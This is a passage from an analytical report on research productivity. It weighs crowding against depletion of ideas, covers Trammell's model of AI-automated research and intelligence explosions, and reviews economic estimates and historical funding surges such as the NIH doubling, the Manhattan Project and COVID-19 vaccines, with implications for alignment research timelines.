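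Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical data contain little information about P, just as traffic on a half-empty road is a poor guide to how many cars the road can carry. AI could abruptly end this shortage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

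What happens next in the model depends on how fast P rises. Suppose that each time technology doubles, ideas become harder to find, so the field needs twice as much effective research to keep growing at the same rate. Suppose also that each doubling quadruples the supply of AI researchers, and that the first doubling takes a year.

If P at least quadruples too, the cap never matters, and Trammell's model gives the conventional result. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. Mathematically, technology becomes infinite within two years, though physical limits would stop the growth long before that.

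If P triples with each doubling, it rises faster than technology but more slowly than the number of researchers. Each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so the explosion still happens, but in theory it takes three years instead of two.

If P doubles, it only just keeps up with the growing difficulty of research, and technology doubles once a year indefinitely. Automation may have raised growth to that rate, but it can't make growth accelerate further, even though the supply of AI researchers keeps quadrupling.

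One of Trammell's two reasons for expecting a cap is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that developers have to learn from some experiments before choosing others. They can't run every possible experiment at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions to try. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs now take three months or more. If each generation of models had to wait for the previous one to finish training, a company could produce at most four a year. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or find ways to reach a given ability with less training, but they found no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow progress.

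The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* suggests, as a suspicion rather than a finding, that AI systems can only become good at solving real problems by encountering them, which takes slow and expensive experience outside the data centre. If so, alignment research would face another wait, because some failures would be discovered only after people had used a system for months.

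The other reason is coordination. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI systems replace people, because copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people are. He also thinks developers could eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied in their thinking than human teams. But raising the cap further is a research problem too, and there are limits to how much of that research can be done in parallel.

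Tom Davidson of Forethought, who co-authored both Chan and colleagues' paper and the Forethought calculation described earlier, has criticised Trammell's model. Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up research as obstacles to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI research by AI compresses years of progress into months. They conclude from historical estimates that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent one, but acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified. Trammell agrees that automation will probably produce a technological explosion, but objects that the estimates come from a period when the cap may not have mattered, so they can't establish how fast the explosion would be. His model does little to predict when AI will first automate research, since the cap becomes important mainly after the number of researchers has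 grown enormously.

### Testing for a minimum time

Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger teams of AI agents work on one fixed problem. It could show whether a task has a minimum time. The table compares two invented tasks. In the first, λ is 0.5 and there is no minimum. The second has eight hours of serial steps and 32 hours of work that any number of agents can share perfectly.

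| Number of agents | Time with λ at 0.5 | Time with an eight-hour minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 | 20 hours | 16 hours |
| 16 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 64 | 5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 256 | 2.5 hours | 8.1 hours |

With up to 16 agents, the two tasks look much alike, and the one with the minimum even seems less crowded at first. The difference becomes clear only with the largest teams. For the second task, an economist who assumed a constant λ would estimate it at 0.66 from teams of one and four agents, but at 0.12 from teams of 16 and 64. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Trammell co-wrote, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore don't assume that the response to extra researchers stays constant.

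Trammell's suggested problem, training NanoGPT more efficiently, already has a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to reach a set standard in the least time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recommends contests of this kind because researchers can use the records to compare agents' progress with people's. In a later analysis of the same contest, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Because this estimate measures only labour cost, it doesn't show whether a hundred people could have found the improvements sooner than ten.

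Trammell's paper also proposes studying the improvements contestants have already made. Suppose one change cuts training time by 10% and another by 5%, and each works equally well without the other. Two teams could have found them at the same time. But if the second change does nothing until the first is in place, contestants probably had to find them in sequence. To map these dependencies, researchers could add each past improvement to the original program, first separately and then in combination. If 20 improvements formed chains of no more than four, a large enough group might have found them all in four rounds.

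This would measure dependence between pieces of code, which can differ from dependence between ideas. A change might work by itself even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier one. The speedrun also has a clear score and quick experiments, so it may be much easier to divide than the conceptual work that worries Soares.

Losing two years is fatal only if alignment has a hard minimum duration that fits into the time available before the loss but not after it. A severe crowding penalty is not enough. If 26 years are available and the minimum is three, losing two does little harm, and if the minimum is 60, the project was going to fail anyway.

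Nobody knows the minimum time the long steps need, so losing a year lowers the chance of success. Suppose the minimum is equally likely to be anything from zero to 50 years. The chance that the long steps fit is then 52% with 26 years left and 48% with 24 years left. If the work that shortened the time left by two years also raises the chance of finishing everything else from 50% to 60%, the overall chance of success rises from 26% to about 29%. On these assumptions, the trade that Soares condemned is a good one.

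With only three years left, the same trade is a bad one. If the researchers lose two of those years, the chance that the long steps fit in the time left falls from 6% to 2%. Even if they were then certain to finish all the other work, the overall chance of finishing would fall from 3% to 2%.

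## Measurements of research productivity across the economy

Arguments about serial steps in alignment research rely on invented numbers, but economists have decades of data on research spending and its results in other fields. The best-known analysis, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), found that research productivity was falling steeply in almost every case it examined. Critics dispute both its measure of productivity and its explanation for the decline, and two recent studies of American companies reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

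### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues use the measure of research productivity described earlier, a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They estimate the denominator by dividing research spending by the pay of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy's OECD review, which shares the title of their paper, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spent $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earned $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earned $80,000. It had the equivalent of 1,000 researchers in both years. Research spending also includes equipment, so the actual headcount may be much lower.

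Computer chips are the clearest case of falling research productivity. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew 35% a year. The research effort needed to sustain that pace grew more than 18-fold, so research productivity halved every ten years. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the larger research effort, and the rest comes from slower growth in economic productivity, which grew only a little over half as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

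The table shows selected results from the 2017 draft of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues). It gives β only where the output is a percentage growth rate.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Depletion exponent (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
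| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | – |
| Listed companies' sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Bloom and colleagues find β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the technology's growth rate. For chips, that is roughly 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. So chips show very mild depletion, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. It fell faster because chip companies expanded their research so quickly that they used up the easier improvements sooner.

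However, the comparison depends on the units. If a chip's usefulness rises with the tenth root of its transistor count, measuring usefulness instead of transistors would raise β from 0.2 to 2.

Research productivity for cotton falls when the economists count only work on better seeds, but rises slightly when they also count work on protecting crops from pests and disease. For corn, it falls either way.

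For diseases, Bloom and colleagues measure the years of life saved per scientific paper or clinical trial. For drugs, they count new approvals in the United States. According to their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), research effort on drugs rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but a later run of approvals reduced the overall fall to a factor of five.

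The company figures are weaker evidence. Research productivity rose at only 12% of the 469 companies in the three-decade sample. But the sample includes only decades in which a company's sales grew, and successful young companies tend to grow more slowly in percentage terms once they are large. Their research budgets usually keep rising, so their measured productivity could fall even if they had plenty of good ideas.

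### Crowding counted as depletion

Bloom and colleagues divide growth by the number of researchers, which sets λ at 1 in their main results. If researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work, the calculation counts the loss as depletion.

The values of β that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the economy, 3.1 with no crowding and 2.4 if λ is 0.75, come from the published study. The next table extends the calculation to lower values of λ, using the 23-fold rise in research effort and the slowdown in growth.

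| Crowding exponent (λ) | β for the US economy | β for computer chips | Increase in pace from doubling the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 19% |

Every row fits the long-run averages equally well. The estimates for the economy are also uncertain because they depend on how research spending is adjusted for pay. Two other adjustments in the online appendix reduce β from 3.1 to 2.5 and 2.6, even with λ at 1.

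Drug research shows how crowding could produce these results. The appendix mentions work by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. A company that abandons a compound has little reason to warn its competitors, who may then spend years on it. Companies could avoid some of this waste by publishing their failures, regardless of how many good drugs remain to be found. Approvals per researcher can't distinguish this duplication from a real shortage of promising compounds.

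### Percentages and new kinds of technology

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was a 1.5% increase at the start but a 1% increase by the end, because yields had grown. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, research productivity fell by a third, even though roughly the same amount of research added as many bushels per acre each year as before.

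Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection doesn't apply to their drug results, which show that the actual number of approvals per researcher fell.

Clancy also summarises a 2021 critique by Guzey and Rischel, who argue that technology advances mainly through new categories of invention. Breeding faster horses may have become very difficult, but people invented the car. A study of horse breeding would have found a severe depletion of ideas just before transport improved enormously.

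Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell even on measures that include the benefits of new inventions. Figures for the whole economy include new kinds of technology, and years of life saved include new kinds of treatment. They acknowledge that inventing new kinds of product could still be as productive as ever if all the additional research went into improving existing products and the amount devoted to inventing new ones stayed constant. They consider this unlikely, because a growing population would presumably assign more people to both.

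Guzey and Rischel also reject the economy-wide measure. Economists calculate productivity as the part of output that measured labour and equipment cannot explain, so it can change for reasons unrelated to technology. Clancy cites work by Vollrath that attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving between regions less often. Those changes would make research look less productive even if researchers were finding ideas at the same rate.

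The blog Nintil rechecked the data behind the chip result. Its author suspected that Intel, by far the biggest spender on research, had become bad at it. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, compared with 2.4-fold for its competitor AMD. Yet between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors became about six times faster on one test and Intel's only 1.5 times faster. But AMD may have benefited from Intel's earlier discoveries, and it doesn't manufacture its own chips, so the author recalculated the result without Intel, using only the manufacturer TSMC and its equipment suppliers. Research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, so the result held.

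Nintil still doubts the explanation. A particle collider is far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but physicists now have computers and better materials to build it with. The author sees no obvious reason why problems should get harder more quickly than tools improve, and recommends studying what holds back each field instead of arguing about the average.

### Companies that get more from each dollar

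Two studies of American companies suggest that good ideas are still available. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, used Census Bureau records of manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a company's output rises when it does more research. They found that the return on an additional dollar of research has risen sharply. But competitors' research has become more effective too, so each company's technology goes out of date sooner.

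Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on research, and its accumulated technology loses 10% of its value each year. The value of that technology settles at $100 million, where new research just replaces the losses. If competitors improve faster and the loss rises to 20% a year, the same spending maintains only $50 million worth of technology. The company could have to double its budget to keep its technology at $100 million, even while getting better at research.

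This explains one company's difficulties better than the economy's. When a competitor's new machine makes an older one obsolete, the older machine's maker loses sales, but customers get a better machine. The economy therefore loses less than the company does, though it gains only the improvement over the old machine. The study also covers only manufacturing.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to Census records from 1977 to 2021 for all private American companies with employees. They found the same puzzle as Bloom and colleagues, with research inputs tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then examined separately whether research was producing fewer ideas and whether ideas were producing less growth.

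Fort and colleagues used patents to measure ideas. The number of patents per research dollar rose across all companies but fell among the listed companies that earlier studies had relied on. Even among listed companies, output per research dollar rose when they counted citations from other companies, or only "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. A company that increased its research spending by 10% typically gained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by the 2010s.

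They also found that companies whose patent collections grew faster tended to increase their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken. The decline was in the growth that patents could not explain, especially after 2002. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Fort and colleagues raise another possibility, that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas. If so, part of the problem would lie in research, because an invention's value to the economy includes what other companies learn from it.

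Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret and cannot patent others, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the unpatented ideas might be the ones getting harder to find. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while the share from information and professional services companies grew. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter patent counts even when research has not changed. The 2026 study adjusts for changes that affect all companies in a given five-year period, but that would not remove the effect of a rule that made software, but not machinery, easier to patent.

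Fort and colleagues and Bloom and colleagues could also both be right. A company with 100 patents needs ten new ones to have 10% more, while a company with 1,000 needs 100. If sales growth depends on the percentage increase in patents, as Fort and colleagues assume when they compare patents with growth, then steady growth requires more and more new patents. Research budgets would have to keep rising even if the cost per patent never rose.

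Which explanation is correct affects how much AI could speed up growth. According to EIG, a think tank where one of the 2026 study's authors works, Bloom and colleagues' account implies that the economy mainly needs more researchers, which AI could supply. If the obstacle comes after researchers have an idea, adding AI researchers would help less. Alignment research could face the same obstacle, because a safety method protects people only if AI companies use it.

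### Direct estimates of λ

Economists have also tried to estimate λ itself, usually by comparing research effort with patents across countries, industries or years. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier results, which range from about 0.1 to 0.85:

| Study | Where | Estimates of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Abdih and Joutz (2006) | International | 0.21 |
| Gong and colleagues (2004) | US and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 |
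| Porter and Stern (2000) | OECD countries | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Kortum (1992, 1993) | US | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Hall and colleagues (1988) | US | 0.16 to 0.34 |

Porter and Stern's results alone cover most of the range, depending on how they account for knowledge that one country gains from another. A tenfold increase in staff would make research 26% faster if λ is 0.1 and about seven times as fast if λ is 0.85. In the invented field at the start of the report, output doubled when staff grew tenfold. A λ of 0.3, which is an ordinary value in this table, would fully explain that result without any depletion.

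Other reviews have similar findings. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Sequeira and Neves that finds fairly strong crowding. An earlier meta-analysis by the same two economists finds weak depletion. Taken alone, these reviews suggest that duplication is the main reason for diminishing returns, whereas Bloom and colleagues' main results suggest that the main reason is a shortage of ideas.

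Much of the disagreement about depletion may come from measuring ideas in different units. The studies in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that report an exponent for the existing stock of ideas imply values of β between about −0.4 and 1, far below Bloom and colleagues' 3.1. Most of those studies measure ideas by patents, whereas the 3.1 refers to the productivity of the whole economy. If productivity grows a third as fast as the stock of patents, a β of 1 measured in patents becomes 3 measured in productivity. Changing units does not change λ, so it cannot explain why the estimates of λ differ so much.

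Some of the low values of λ probably reflect poor data. Random errors in the count of researchers tend to pull an estimate towards zero, because part of the apparent change in their number never happened. Delays between hiring and results have the same effect. If a new researcher takes four years to produce a patent, comparing the number of researchers and patents in the same year will miss most of that researcher's contribution. Erdil and colleagues add that estimates can change substantially with an economist's assumptions about random variation in progress.

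Estimates from individual companies have a different fault, which is that they don't measure the gain to the whole field. Suppose two companies are racing to patent the same battery, and one wins by doubling its staff. It gains a patent that its competitor would otherwise have had, and the world still gets one battery. The winner's figures would make extra researchers look highly productive even though the field gained little from them. Company estimates can also err in the other direction, because a company's own patents leave out whatever its discoveries contribute to other companies' research. So the rise from 0.26 to 0.48 that Fort and colleagues found does not mean that λ for a whole field has nearly doubled.

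### From the average to one young field

Average research productivity can stay steady while productivity falls in every field. Suppose each new field produces 100 results a year per 1,000 researchers, and that rate halves every decade. An economy with equal numbers of researchers in a new field, a ten-year-old field and a twenty-year-old field averages 58 results per 1,000 researchers. If a new field opens every decade and the oldest closes, the average stays at 58. If no new field opens and researchers stay in their fields, it falls to 29 in ten years. Each field declines at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the opening of new fields.

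The average is of little use to a funder choosing a budget for one of those fields. The newest field's productivity will halve over the next decade in either economy.

Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. They suggest that in some areas ideas may become easier to find at first, and harder only later. A young field may still be acquiring the basic tools and concepts that make further discoveries possible, so alignment research could have a negative β today and a positive one in ten years.

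These studies are therefore more useful for identifying plausible outcomes for alignment than for choosing between them. In the 2017 draft, β ranges from −0.9 for cotton to 7.2 for corn, though both figures are for American agriculture over the same 40 years. Falling output per researcher would be unsurprising in alignment, but either exponent could cause it, and the published estimates of λ are low enough that crowding could explain much of it.

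The same problem would affect an average measure of research productivity in alignment. Interpretability might be getting harder while research on supervising teams of AI agents is just beginning, and the average would depend partly on how many people had moved from one to the other.

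## What sudden increases in research funding achieved

A sudden change in the number of researchers would distinguish crowding from depletion, and funding surges are the closest thing to such a change. But the money first has to pay for additional researchers, and in the best-documented surge much of it did not.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion a year to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the rise at 76% after consumer-price inflation, compared with 40% over the previous decade. Adjusted for research costs, which rose faster than consumer prices, the increase was 66%. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and the budget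 did not rise in the next two years.

*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) notes that a coalition in Congress had pushed for the extra NIH money, and that the size and speed of the increase surprised the scientists who received it. By 2003, the NIH was making 47% more grants than in the mid-1990s, and the average grant was 23% larger after inflation. Applications rose by 43%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%.

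The number of researchers grew much more slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen report that during the doubling, senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13% and postdocs, who hold a doctorate but work in temporary posts, by 18%. American universities could not train many extra people in time because a PhD takes too long, so laboratories recruited abroad. *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, a study of the market for biomedical scientists, attributes the rise in postdocs largely to people with foreign doctorates.

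There is little evidence that the surge in funding produced much extra science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite figures showing that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories rose each year, but no faster than before. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the national budget for basic research without producing a larger share of the country's scientific papers. Hur and colleagues compared biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields before and after the surge. Biomedical postdocs stayed in their posts about six months longer, but the number of papers each published did not change significantly. Green-card holders were an exception, publishing 44% more, though the sample contained only 492 of them.

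These results may not reflect the severe crowding they seem to show. If each researcher published as much as before and the headcount rose by 13% to 18%, total output also rose by 13% to 18%. Measuring research effort by the NIH's inflation-adjusted budget therefore gives a λ of about 0.24 to 0.33, while measuring it by headcount gives about 1, which would mean no crowding. Neither estimate is very reliable, because papers vary enormously in value and the headcount leaves out students and technicians. Still, the gap between them suggests that the main difficulty with the doubling was turning money into researchers.

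### Higher pay and the cost of changing topics

Some of the money in a surge goes to people who would have done the research anyway. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that government research spending raises scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The number of scientists responds only weakly to pay in the short run, so employers bid against each other for the same people. If a budget rises by 50% and pay rises by 20%, the funder gets only 25% more of researchers' time.

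Goolsbee concluded that estimates of how much research government funding buys may be 30% to 50% too high if they ignore the rise in researchers' wages. If so, a programme that seemed to buy 100 units of research would have bought between 67 and 77. Companies without a government contract also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research of their own.

Other economists find that public funding leads to more private research. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from a think tank that favors such spending, cites an estimate of 27 extra cents of private research for each public dollar. Both effects can occur, since wages rise within months while companies may take years to build on publicly funded discoveries. Higher pay may also eventually attract more people into science.

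A funder can also try to recruit scientists from neighbouring subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied scientists' responses to NIH grants for research on particular topics and found that it took a substantial amount of money to persuade them to move even to marginally different work. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a small change in direction required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the topic's closeness to a scientist's existing work mattered much more than the size of the award.

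Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may more than cover this cost. But because moving people is expensive, a funder who offers everyone a small premium will mostly get proposals from people whose work was already close to the topic.

Researchers who move further from their field may do worse for a while, or permanently. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines PhD applicants at a large American research university. The further applicants moved from their previous discipline, the less likely they were to be admitted. Among those who enrolled, the average move lowered the chance of graduating in a given year by 10.7%, and there was no reliable evidence that they made up for this by publishing more influential work. The university presumably admitted the most promising switchers, so the effect on a typical switcher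 could be larger.

Established scientists face a similar "pivot penalty". Ryan Hill and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This also held for scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020. At the start of a surge, newcomers to a field therefore contribute less than the same number of researchers already working in it. Some of that loss should shrink as they learn the subject, but the PhD results do not guarantee this.

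### The slump after 2003

A surge in funding can create a shortage of jobs even if the budget never falls. Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists and 4% leave each year, so it needs 400 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it grows steadily to 15,000 over five years, it needs 1,400 newcomers in the first year and 1,560 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 600 a year. Nearly a thousand people a year who began training during the boom will then find no job in the field, even though it is 50% larger than before. If the same growth took 20 years, the field would need 840 newcomers in the last year of growth and 600 a year after that.

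By 2007 the NIH budget was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer prices, and 10.9% below after adjusting for research costs. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, applications for the NIH's standard project grant rose by 18% between 2003 and 2006, while awards fell by 19%. The success rate dropped from 20.5% to 14.7% for scientists seeking their first such grant, and from 35% to 24% for those who had held one before.

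Scientists applied more often because each application had become less likely to succeed. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every grant they won, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, Freeman and Van Reenen's shorter account. A second proposal may help the scientist who writes it, but when the number of grants is fixed, it mainly takes money from someone else and adds to reviewers' work. This is also crowding, but it comes from competition for funds and can get worse after a surge ends. *The writing on the wall*, an essay on the troubles of American biomedicine, partly blames universities, which had hired investigators, built laboratories and made salaries dependent on grants as if the growth would continue.

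Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". He suspects that the competition afterwards was bad for innovative research, but acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened without the doubling.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend growing gradually. They assume that doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles the disruption from hiring people and building laboratories. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 1,000 people in one year causes five times as much total disruption as hiring 200 a year for five years.

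This penalty comes from growing quickly and disappears when the growth stops, whereas the crowding described by λ in the standard equation comes from a field's size. Estimating λ from the first year of a surge would combine the two effects and overstate how crowded the field will be once it has settled down. Recovery from rapid growth takes only a few years of stable funding, but biomedical researchers did not get that.

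### What it costs to finish sooner

Gradual growth is little use to a funder with a deadline, who needs to know how much more it costs to work faster. Part of that extra cost is unrelated to congestion. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered a problem with many possible solutions, each of which would probably fail. Suppose there are ten approaches, and each costs $1 million, takes a year and has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%, in whatever order a manager tries them.

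| Schedule | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, stopping at the first success | $4.5 million | 4.5 years |
| Five, then the other five if those fail | $6.6 million | 1.3 years |
| All ten at once | $10 million | 1 year |

Replacing the slowest schedule with two batches saves over three years for $2.2 million. Saving another four months costs $3.4 million more. Because the teams in this example don't get in one another's way, the extra cost comes from paying for attempts that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. The actual cost is often higher, because attempts that all run at once can't learn from one another. Scherer concluded that parallel work becomes more attractive as the benefits of success increase.

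Companies face a similar choice when they develop products. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) examined 29 product innovations, including how far the companies overlapped stages of the work and whether faster schedules would have been more profitable. It expressed the cost of speed as an elasticity, the percentage by which a project's cost rises when its managers shorten it by 1%.

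In the standard equation, that elasticity equals 1/λ − 1 for a fixed piece of research. If λ is 0.75, halving the time raises the cost by 26%. If λ is 0.5, the cost doubles, and if λ is 0.25, it is eight times as high. Development projects are an imperfect guide to research, because their managers usually know what they are trying to build. Mansfield and colleagues also relied on managers' estimates to work out the best schedules, and a manager may misjudge the cost of a schedule the company never tried.

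### American research in the Second World War

In June 1941, President Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to run research for the war. It signed over 2,000 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, far more than the government had previously invested in research (*Second World War and the Direction of Medical Innovation*). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) points out that the office started dozens of programmes, including radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and the atomic bomb. People who want to repeat its success usually invoke the last of these, the Manhattan Project.

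The Manhattan Project spent heavily on parallel attempts to make bomb fuel. In late 1942, nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale. The project built one plant that enriched uranium with magnets, another that forced uranium gas through porous barriers, and reactors that made plutonium. It gave up on centrifuges, and in 1944 it added a third enrichment plant, which used heat. None of the enrichment plants could by itself produce enough bomb-grade uranium in time, so engineers fed the output of one into the next.

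The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. But over 80% of the money went to the sites that made the fuel, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Most of these people were building and running factories, so the project is weak evidence about how many researchers can usefully work on one problem.

The Manhattan Project also had to wait for at least one step that could not be done in parallel with the others. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In the spring of 1944, the first samples from a reactor turned out to contain an isotope that would start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. Theorists had worried about this, but nobody could measure the problem until a reactor had produced the material. The laboratory then shifted most of its effort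 to a different design, which compressed the plutonium with explosives. It could change course quickly because a small group had been working on that design since 1943.

Penicillin is a better comparison, because the government backed two routes to the same drug and only one succeeded. Companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks, and American production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945. Hundreds of chemists in Britain and the United States tried and failed to make penicillin without the mould, which John Sheehan managed only in 1957. Both groups had the same urgency and plenty of resources, but the companies were enlarging a process that already worked, while the chemists needed methods that nobody had invented yet.

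### The war on cancer

American campaigners wanted to apply the wartime approach to cancer, and some hoped for a cure by the country's bicentenary in 1976. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million that year to about $815 million in 1977, more than doubling after inflation. For the rest of the decade, the budget did not keep up with prices.

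There was no cure for cancer by 1976. The American death rate from the disease, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, but much of the decline is because people smoke less.

Some of the programme's money went into a search for viruses that cause human cancers. The search found few, but research on tumour viruses in animals helped show that ordinary cells carry genes that can turn them cancerous. That discovery took decades to produce treatments. The history of the leukaemia drug imatinib shows why. In 1960, researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients with one type of leukaemia. In 1973, Janet Rowley showed that it arose when two chromosomes exchanged pieces. In the 1980s, other researchers identified the faulty enzyme the exchange produces, and in the 1990s researchers developed a drug to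 block it. American regulators approved the drug in 2001.

More money might have shortened several of these steps, but nobody could have designed a drug against an enzyme before knowing which one to block. The later treatments show that good ideas had not run out by 1980, though someone assessing the research that year might have concluded that they had, because spending had risen greatly with little effect on deaths.

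### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March. Vaccines commonly take ten years or more to develop, but US regulators authorised one from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December, eleven months after the sequence came out.

Much of the time saved came from overlapping stages that companies normally complete in order. Developers prepared large trials while small ones were still running, and regulators examined data as they arrived. The American government's Operation Warp Speed spent more than $10 billion and backed six vaccines based on three technologies. It paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This risked paying for doses that would have to be thrown away, but thousands of people were dying every day, so speed was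 worth far more than the money.

More volunteers could shorten some of the remaining waiting. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough volunteers catch the disease, and twice as many volunteers reach that number of infections about twice as fast. Pfizer's trial enrolled over 43,000 people and needed only 170 cases for its final analysis. Enrolling more people could not shorten the three weeks required between its two doses, or the roughly two months of safety data that American regulators wanted after the second.

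The science behind the vaccines took much longer than eleven months. Researchers showed in 1990 that messenger RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within a cell, could make a mouse produce a chosen protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to reduce the strong immune reaction it caused. Other scientists developed the fatty particles that carry it into cells, and an approved drug used such particles by 2018. Work on related viruses, including the one that causes MERS, had shown how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

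So the money made the last stage of a project that had been under way for 30 years very fast. If the virus had appeared in 1990, the same $10 billion could not have produced a messenger RNA vaccine in eleven months, though an older technology might still have worked.

### Why successful crash programmes are misleading

Governments are more likely to start a crash research programme when scientists tell them that success is close. Physicists had discovered fission before the Manhattan Project began, Alexander Fleming had found penicillin in 1928, and COVID-19 vaccine developers already had messenger RNA technology. Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the Second World War for this kind of reason.

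The bias could be large. Suppose a surge in funding would make research ten times as fast in two fields out of ten, where the science is ready, and only 10% faster in the other eight. If governments fund surges only in the first two, every surge on record will have made research ten times as fast. A funder who picks a field at random should expect research to become less than three times as fast on average, and will most likely get a gain of only 10%.

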